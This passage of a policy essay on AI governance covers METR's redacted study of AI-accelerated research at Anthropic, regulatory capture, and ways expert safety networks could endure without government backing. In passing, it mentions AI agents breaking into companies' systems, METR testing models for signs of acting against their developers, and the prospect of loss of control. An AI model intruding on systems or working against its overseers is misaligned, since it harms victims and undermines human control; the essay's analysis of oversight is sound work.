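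The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov tried to correct the problem by studying "nonregimes", issues on which states reached no policy agreement. His *Science and International Environmental Policy* compares ozone and acid rain with deforestation and coral reef loss. *Science and International Environmental Nonregimes* examines a more obscure failure, Arctic haze, a form of cross-border air pollution. Researchers rediscovered it in 1971, but no regime formed, and by 2000 the opportunity had passed. The paper attributes the failure mainly to factors connected with the science. If that is right, studying failures may strengthen the case that knowledge matters, though it would also show how often knowledge falls short.

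Other fields have the same gap. Henderson, of the University of Toronto, complains that research on how policies spread between governments still concentrates on policies that somebody adopted, and finds little agreement on what counts as a negative case. Experts' own explanations are another source of bias. Löblová (2018) notes in *Epistemic communities and experts in health policy-making* that the public health community tends to blame failure on its own poor communication, while theories of the policy process suggest other explanations. Specialists who think this way will also credit their successes to persuasion.

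A fairer sample would consist of cases where experts raised an alarm or a government lost interest, whatever the outcome. For example, a researcher could list every scientific programme that a government cut in a given decade, then follow the specialists for ten years and record which of the five jobs they still did. The researcher would need records from ministries and companies as well as the experts' memoirs. Peters and Hogwood took a similar approach when they counted every federal reorganisation instead of picking famous ones. The cases here include some clear defeats, which helps, but all of them concern problems that governments had already agreed to manage, and none involves a network that disappeared.

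### Where AI falls

Like the CFC industry, the AI industry has few leading producers, so a handful of companies can change its position quickly, as DuPont did in 1986 and the four biggest AI developers did in September 2026. The break-ins in the summer of 2026 also gave governments something visible to react to, much as the ozone hole did.

AI changes much faster than the IPCC's assessment cycle, which takes five to seven years. METR estimated in 2025 that the length of task AI can complete alone doubles every seven months. At that rate, it would double just over ten times in a six-year cycle, growing about 1,250-fold, and a report on that schedule would describe systems that nobody used any more. AI's progress is also getting harder to track. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update on public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report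 that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

AI specialists also lack an agreed measure of risk. Estimates of ozone loss swung widely in the early 1980s, but everyone was estimating the same quantity, and economists could later turn it into a number of deaths. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides AI risks into three groups: misuse by people, systems that pursue goals nobody intended, and wider social damage such as the concentration of power. Grey and Segerie acknowledge that many risks do not fit these groups, citing an analysis of more than 1,600 documented ones. A tester can measure how well a model hacks, but no accepted formula converts the result into expected harm.

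Grey and Segerie also list competition between developers and coordination failures as factors that worsen every kind of AI risk. This is the mackerel problem again, since a company that slows down alone leaves more of the market to its rivals. Unlike DuPont, it cannot easily sell something else, because customers want the same general abilities that cause the concern. In this respect, AI companies are closer to oil producers. A temporary slowdown would cost them less than giving up the product, so they may be able to afford some limits.

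AI's military value makes it more like the nuclear case. Ozone negotiators faced no military contest over CFCs. Models that find security flaws are useful to armies and spies, so governments have reason both to test them and to keep the results secret. The American tests for "covered frontier models" are already classified, and the nuclear record suggests that outside experts will struggle to check classified work.

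### Experts on the payroll

The ozone treaty's technology panel could at first leave out CFC producers, but AI governance could not do without AI companies' staff, because the companies employ many of the leading specialists. Whether their involvement amounts to improper influence depends on what the companies gain from it.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) give the most systematic account in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* They define regulatory capture as a policy that goes against the public interest and that industry brought about by influencing policymakers, so corporate lobbying for a good rule doesn't count. They identified 15 ways industry can exert influence, then interviewed 17 specialists from universities, government and civil society about American AI policy.

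| Route of influence | Interviewees who raised it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 of 17 | Steering discussion towards some problems and away from others, or supplying the default standards and measurements |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying by companies and trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Directing research agendas or promoting particular researchers |
| Information management | 9 | Controlling what officials learn, and when |

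The interviewees worried mainly that capture would produce weak rules or none. David Sacks used the term in nearly the opposite sense, closer to an older idea, associated with the economist George Stigler, that strict rules protect established firms from newcomers. Both can happen. Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of some companies that accuse others of capture when it suits their own interests.

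Seventeen interviews can show what specialists fear, but not how often industry got what it wanted. Wei and colleagues also think some industry participation is desirable, because regulators need the expertise. Their account is most useful for identifying which of the five jobs are exposed to industry influence. Industry affects standards and the choice of problems through agenda-setting, and it affects monitoring and assessment through information management.

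### What METR could and could not see

METR's study of Anthropic is the best available test of that exposure, because the evaluators were capable, the company was unusually cooperative, and the public still cannot check the result. METR examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own AI development. If models could improve their successors with less and less human help, regulators would have much less time to respond to each new model.

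Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. Anthropic showed METR test scores for unreleased models and internal figures on training, but could decline individual requests. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

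The evaluators found that a score combining many benchmarks rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other defensible versions of the calculation gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. They ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration.

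The benchmark figures alone would not justify much confidence in that conclusion. The team had other evidence, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative. Their agreement let Anthropic remove anything that was not already public. METR could say that material had been removed and whether any finding depended on it, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Anthropic explained that the details might help other developers go faster. METR told readers that they would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

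The redactions were not typical of METR's work. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models for signs that AI agents might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Companies may find it easier to disclose that a model misbehaves than how they build the next one. If so, outsiders will see least of the evidence about how fast AI is developing, which affects how long governments have to act.

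Private access improved the public record. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, while METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had already found in May that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey, but Anthropic still gave METR deeper access in August.

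British MPs then asked for the missing evidence. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify and broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, replied the same day, asking to see the full report in confidence by 11 December. Byrne wrote that the company's reasoning added to concerns that AI developers put competition ahead of public safety. Confidential disclosure would meet the objection that publication helps rivals, so Anthropic will need a different argument if it refuses again.

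Ozone scientists never needed this kind of permission, because anyone with the right instruments could measure the atmosphere and check the results of Farman's and Montzka's teams. The evidence on AI research stays inside the company until the company releases it. Outsiders can test public models, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could suggest a single jump in the spring of 2026, while the unreleased ones make a lasting acceleration much more likely. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

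### What insiders know

The case for relying on company staff is stronger than it first appears. Mowshowitz argues that people at Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying publicly for months that development was accelerating, and that outsiders should have believed them. Some good outside forecasters did not believe them. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

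Working inside a company is not enough to measure how much AI speeds up its work, however. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR considered this very weak evidence and put the figure for the company's models at about two. The two figures measure different things, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for a training run. Staff also disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

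Insiders have leverage too, because a company that lost many of its researchers could not easily replace them. Universities and foundations cannot make a comparable threat. But even the employees who signed the July statement on pacing asked the government for help. Employees who disclose what they know also risk a reprimand like the one the Canadian fisheries scientist received.

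## What could AI safety networks do to last without government support?

AI safety networks could depend less on any single sponsor, host or company, which should let them keep producing tests, assessments and draft rules while a government neglects the work. But they still have to rely on others, such as insurers, large customers, US states or the EU, to bind developers.

### Spreading the money

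Monitoring and assessment need steady funding, so they gain most from having several sponsors. Suppose a testing group gets all its money from one government, which has a 20 percent chance of pulling out during a lull in political interest. If four equal sponsors replace it, each with the same 20 percent chance and each deciding independently, the chance that all four leave and the group closes is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent. The group still loses a fifth of its budget on average, and the chance that at least one sponsor leaves is 59 percent, but each departure removes only a quarter of the budget.

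The arithmetic fails if the sponsors move together. Four governments that all take their lead from Washington are not much safer than one.

Some donors already pay for AI safety work outside the United States and China. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for proposals, offers about $10 million for work on how other countries can make AI safer, for example by testing models or checking that rivals keep an agreement. Most grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million. That would support a good number of small teams, but it is far less than the £100 million Britain initially put into its testing taskforce.

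Private donors also bring conflicts of interest. The journalist Nafeez Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the UN's AI panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed. People who care enough about advanced AI to fund research on its dangers have often invested in it too. A network with ten such donors may look diversified but still depend on the fortunes of one industry.

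### An assessment run by scientists

Scientific societies could run a standing assessment, much as American universities took over nominating IPCC authors. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) proposed that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in 2024, do for AI some of what the IPCC does for climate. Researchers produce plenty of evidence and the report that Bengio chairs summarises it, but Bommasani found no body that establishes what scientists agree on. The UN has since created its panel, which may fill part of this gap.

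The proposal starts with cheap trials. A working group would meet all year and present its conclusions at NeurIPS. For one year, the conference would also invite papers that survey scientists' opinions or try to reconcile conflicting evidence. Organisers would hold debates and poll researchers before and after the conference to see how far they agree.

Bommasani gives two examples of questions the conference could settle. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general models to test them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but scientists have not agreed which tests qualify. They also disagree about using computing power to decide which models a law covers, as Biden's order did. Some support it, some think it a poor proxy for risk, and others would combine it with other measures. The conference could therefore help with standards as well as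 assessment, and agreement on either question would be useful in Brussels or Sacramento even if nobody in Washington wanted it.

Bommasani argues that NeurIPS could address policy, though many researchers would consider that outside a scientific conference's role. It already accepts policy papers and could stick to questions that depend on expertise, such as which tests to trust. Some think AI researchers disagree too much for this, but Bommasani points out that climate scientists disagreed too, and that people who disagree about the danger can still agree on how to measure it. The measurement argument is the stronger one, because the climate comparison understates the difficulty for AI. Climate scientists were at least estimating the same physical quantities. Bommasani also concedes that seeking consensus can push extreme possibilities out of a report, and those are what AI experts disagree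 about most.

The main weakness is industry influence. AI companies provide much of the conference's money, some of its leaders and many of its attendees. Bommasani thinks NeurIPS could manage this as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. That seems optimistic, because a conference can't step aside from its main funders the way a reviewer can step aside from a paper.

### Access that outlasts an administration

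Evaluators could ask for multi-year contracts that let them test every new model and publish their findings, with a neutral party to rule on disputed redactions. METR's experience at Anthropic shows why the neutral party matters. These contracts would mainly help with monitoring, and they would not lapse when a president left office.

Legislators could go further and require access. In September 2026, the leaders of more than 30 mostly European countries signed a call by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and incident reporting, according to *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026).

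Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) suggest in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that trusted intermediaries could collect companies' private data, remove or combine the sensitive details, and pass the result to scientists. This would answer the objection that disclosure helps competitors, but readers would have to trust the intermediaries' choices about what to remove or combine.

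A company will sign a contract only on terms it finds acceptable. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, warn that developers may be less willing to let one institute test their models if they know it will share the results with others. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, named access to models as a main obstacle to any joint international safety project.

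Companies would find it harder to refuse evaluators access if a law required it. Britain's institute still depended on voluntary access in early 2026 because Parliament had not passed a law requiring evaluations. Its mandate had also shifted twice in 15 months, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). A law that gives access to one government office has the same weakness as the US National Climate Assessment, which is still required by law while the administration picks its authors. Legislators could instead give access to several accredited evaluators and let them sue if a company refuses. A lawsuit forced the EPA to set a date for its decision on ozone.

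### Incident reporting outside government

AI safety networks could follow the example of internet security. In 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disrupted large parts of the internet, and the response was chaotic. The American government funded a coordination centre, but it never became a world authority. Companies, universities and countries set up their own response teams, and in 1990 some of these formed the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) to exchange information. Komaitis thinks AI needs the same arrangement, with experts close to where problems occur and common procedures connecting them. A researcher in Nairobi might notice a failure in a local language that a Silicon Valley tester would miss.

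Safety networks could publish reports of AI incidents, which would help with monitoring and keep the issue on the agenda. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that specialists at a workshop wanted a trusted third party, outside both government and industry, to share information. The OECD already monitors AI incidents and recorded about 400 in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024, according to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). The dangers did not necessarily grow twentyfold, because by 2024 many more people were using AI and many more were watching for incidents.

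The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) describes a cheaper option for the UN, in which governments collect the data and the UN compiles it, much as the World Health Organization does for epidemics. The data would then have gaps wherever a government lost interest.

But AI companies hold most of the information. Internet security teams shared what they knew because a flaw in one network threatened the others, whereas an AI company that reports its own model's misbehaviour mostly harms its own reputation. A company whose systems an AI agent has broken into has less reason to protect the agent's developer, so safety networks might sensibly start by collecting reports from victims. Outsiders can also monitor public models for unusual behaviour, as financial regulators monitor trading before they inspect a firm. Chatham House,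 the British think tank, recommends this as a stopgap that gives only a partial view.

### Insurers, buyers, states and the EU

A safety standard has more effect when someone with power over developers adopts it. Insurers could charge more, or refuse cover, when a company skips independent testing. American fire insurers did something similar in the 1890s, when they began backing Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical goods. Pricing the risk is harder for AI because insurers rely on past losses, and a rare catastrophe has no such record. Private insurers would not cover the full cost of a nuclear accident either, and in 1957 Congress limited the industry's liability. Insurance may therefore do more to prevent hacking and everyday failures than to prevent the disasters that safety researchers fear most.

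Large buyers such as hospital groups and banks have good reason to ask for test results, and they could demand them before signing a contract. Like seafood certification, though, this rewards careful sellers without restraining the rest, and many customers will want the most capable model whatever its test results.

Networks could also address investors, a less obvious audience. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a small body that would ask AI companies who really controls their decisions and publish whether the answers hold up. Its members would come from AI safety, law, institutional investment, an industry that uses AI, and a field with long experience of accountability, such as public health. The body could not stop a company, but investors would see that the company had gone ahead without a good answer. That would matter more to a company about to sell shares.

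Of these audiences, only US states and the EU can fully bind companies' behaviour, because they can fine them. California has already turned expert advice into law. But these governments are under pressure too. Trump has tried to block state AI laws, and *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) describes the EU as retreating from safety towards competitiveness because of industry lobbying and fear of an American backlash. Networks are therefore safer with several audiences, just as they are safer with several sponsors.

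### Proposals ready for the next shock

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rapid international progress may be possible only after a crisis makes inaction too damaging. They studied the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic, and concluded that governments respond best when institutions, expertise and monitoring already exist. The Option Space, a newsletter that compared past disasters, likewise found that cooperation seemed to depend on conditions in place beforehand.

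Experts can draft agreements in advance that governments could adopt quickly. The United States and its partners drafted limits on HFC refrigerants years before governments agreed to the Kigali Amendment in 2016. Chatham House recommends settling a draft's main obligations and wording in advance, dividing it into modules that governments can match to the crisis, and relying on existing bodies to enforce it. Drafting costs little and helps experts develop standards and keep AI risk on the agenda.

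Wilkinson and colleagues published a month before Anthropic's disclosure about Mythos. The disclosure prompted Washington to act, as they had predicted, but it did not produce the international cooperation they hoped for. Politicians also take only the parts of a proposal that suit them, and no draft can prevent that. Trump, for example, limited pre-release testing to hacking.

Experts can treat Britain's G20 presidency as a deadline. Krasodomski (2026) writes in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain could use the presidency to lead efforts to prevent loss of control over AI, but only if the United States and China take part.

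### Should governments own the assessment?

Independent scientists work faster than groups that include governments, which can delay an assessment. But governments take an assessment more seriously when they have helped to make it.

Ho and colleagues, who included Bengio and staff at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, proposed an intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI to establish a scientific position on risks and opportunities. They expected it to have to fight attempts to politicise it. The World Internet Conference report, led by Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, calls for a system centred on the UN. A 2023 proposal from the Carnegie Endowment gave scientists a larger role. Co-written by Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI work, it called for an International Panel on AI Safety to circulate validated research and build consensus. It left open how to pay for the panel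 and how to keep it out of politics.

The same argument divided the negotiators who created the UN panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted governments to have some administrative guidance over the panel and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence, and they largely won. Because governments could not agree on detailed principles, they passed a vague resolution that did not say how the panel would settle its own rules. Almost everyone wanted the panel to be independent of large technology companies, though a few of its members work for them.

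Pouget and colleagues proposed two assessments. The UN would produce a broad report every few years with heavy government involvement, as the IPCC does, and independent scientists with full editorial control would write a yearly report on advanced AI. Pouget and colleagues compared three possible hosts for the yearly report. "Robustness" here means working without distortion by political or commercial disputes.

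| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The International Science Council is a federation of scientific bodies, and its predecessor co-sponsored the 1985 Villach meeting on climate. It would suit a network that wanted distance from governments. However, the council often raises money project by project, so it would need a long-term donor.

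The UN made its own panel the independent one, nearly the opposite of what Pouget and colleagues advised. So far that looks like the better choice, because the panel published quickly while the IPCC is still waiting for governments to agree on dates. But the United States, which voted against the panel's members, has no stake in its findings.

One compromise is to copy the UN's committee on atomic radiation. Governments supply its data, request reports and comment on drafts, but they do not approve the text. The General Assembly later acknowledges the result. Pouget and colleagues thought this model would suit AI less well, because radiation science is fairly stable and has less to do with commerce and security. After the IPCC's deadlock, having reports that no government can veto seems worth that risk.

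### The future of the institute network

The network of government testing institutes does not exist independently of governments, and proposals for its future try to change that. Adan and colleagues suggested full membership for countries with established institutes, a lesser tier for newcomers, and observer status for companies, to limit industry influence. Chinese universities or individual scientists might join on the lower tiers if governments would not accept the Chinese government as a member. A secretariat and a joint fund would keep work going and help poorer members. They thought Britain and the United States would probably hold the secretariat's permanent seats, which looks risky now.

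*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* reports that the United States has withdrawn from joint testing commitments, though AISI (2026), the British institute, still listed it as a member when the network met in Seoul in 2026. A joint fund would protect the network from this kind of partial withdrawal better than permanent seats would. Some of the work could survive even if the institutes closed. For example, Britain has made Inspect, its software for testing models, available to anyone.

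Chatham House also proposes giving the institutes a formal role in emergencies, with rapid-response teams from allied countries. That would make the institutes harder to abolish, but it would also tie them more closely to ministers.

ICANN, the non-profit that manages internet domain names, is a precedent for becoming fully independent of a government. An American agency appointed its first board. Kerry and colleagues recount that the US government later gave up its role and the board became answerable to the internet's "stakeholders". But the US government did this willingly, and a government is much less likely to give up control of AI tests that bear on its national security.

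The AI summits that began at Bletchley have a similar weakness. Countries have agreed to host them until 2028, but each host sets the agenda and the secretariat is improvised, according to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026). The paper recommends a lasting secretariat and separate technical meetings, so that the work on frontier AI does not depend on whether the next host is interested in it.

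### Should experts carry a policy that voters have dropped?

Voters sometimes drop a policy on purpose. Trump campaigned on repealing Biden's AI order, won, and repealed it. Voters didn't elect METR or the Astralis Foundation and can't remove them, so a network that continues the old policy could be seen as resisting an election result.

How serious this is depends on the job. Measuring a model's hacking ability and publishing the result takes no decision away from anyone and doesn't harm voters who oppose regulation. But Adan and colleagues would keep the question of how much danger is acceptable out of the institute network altogether, because it is more a matter of values than of evidence.

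Governments can lose interest in an issue without deciding to, and often without consulting anyone. Some elected bodies, such as California's legislature, had not dropped AI risk in 2025, and experts who advise them are working through elected governments. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) contrasts the UN panel, which all 193 member states established, with a G7 summit where national leaders met technology executives. Many of those 193 governments do not hold free elections, so UN support can show that governments consent but not that voters do.

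Supporters of regulation often say the public is on their side. The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), a declaration by former heads of government, Nobel laureates and AI specialists, calls for urgency that "reflects both scientific evidence and public concern". Public concern may well be real, but the declaration doesn't show how much more people would pay for AI, or how much quality they would give up, to make it safer.

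The best defense of unelected experts is that if they withdraw, companies, which are also unelected, will make the choices with less information in public. But this argument supports scrutiny of companies more strongly than it supports binding rules. It is a weak defense of standards that insurers and buyers impose on people who never voted for them, or of treaties that experts draft for a crisis, when legislators have little time to object. Wilkinson and colleagues want courts and legislatures to oversee emergency powers. Experts could also publish their drafts early, so that opponents have time to challenge them.

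*Who Can Say No?* includes a stricter safeguard, under which its proposed body would close, and announce the closure, if no laboratory or fund took part within two years. This rule would stop a network from continuing without any demand for it, but it would also have shut down the ozone scientists' work early in the Reagan administration, before the government changed its position.
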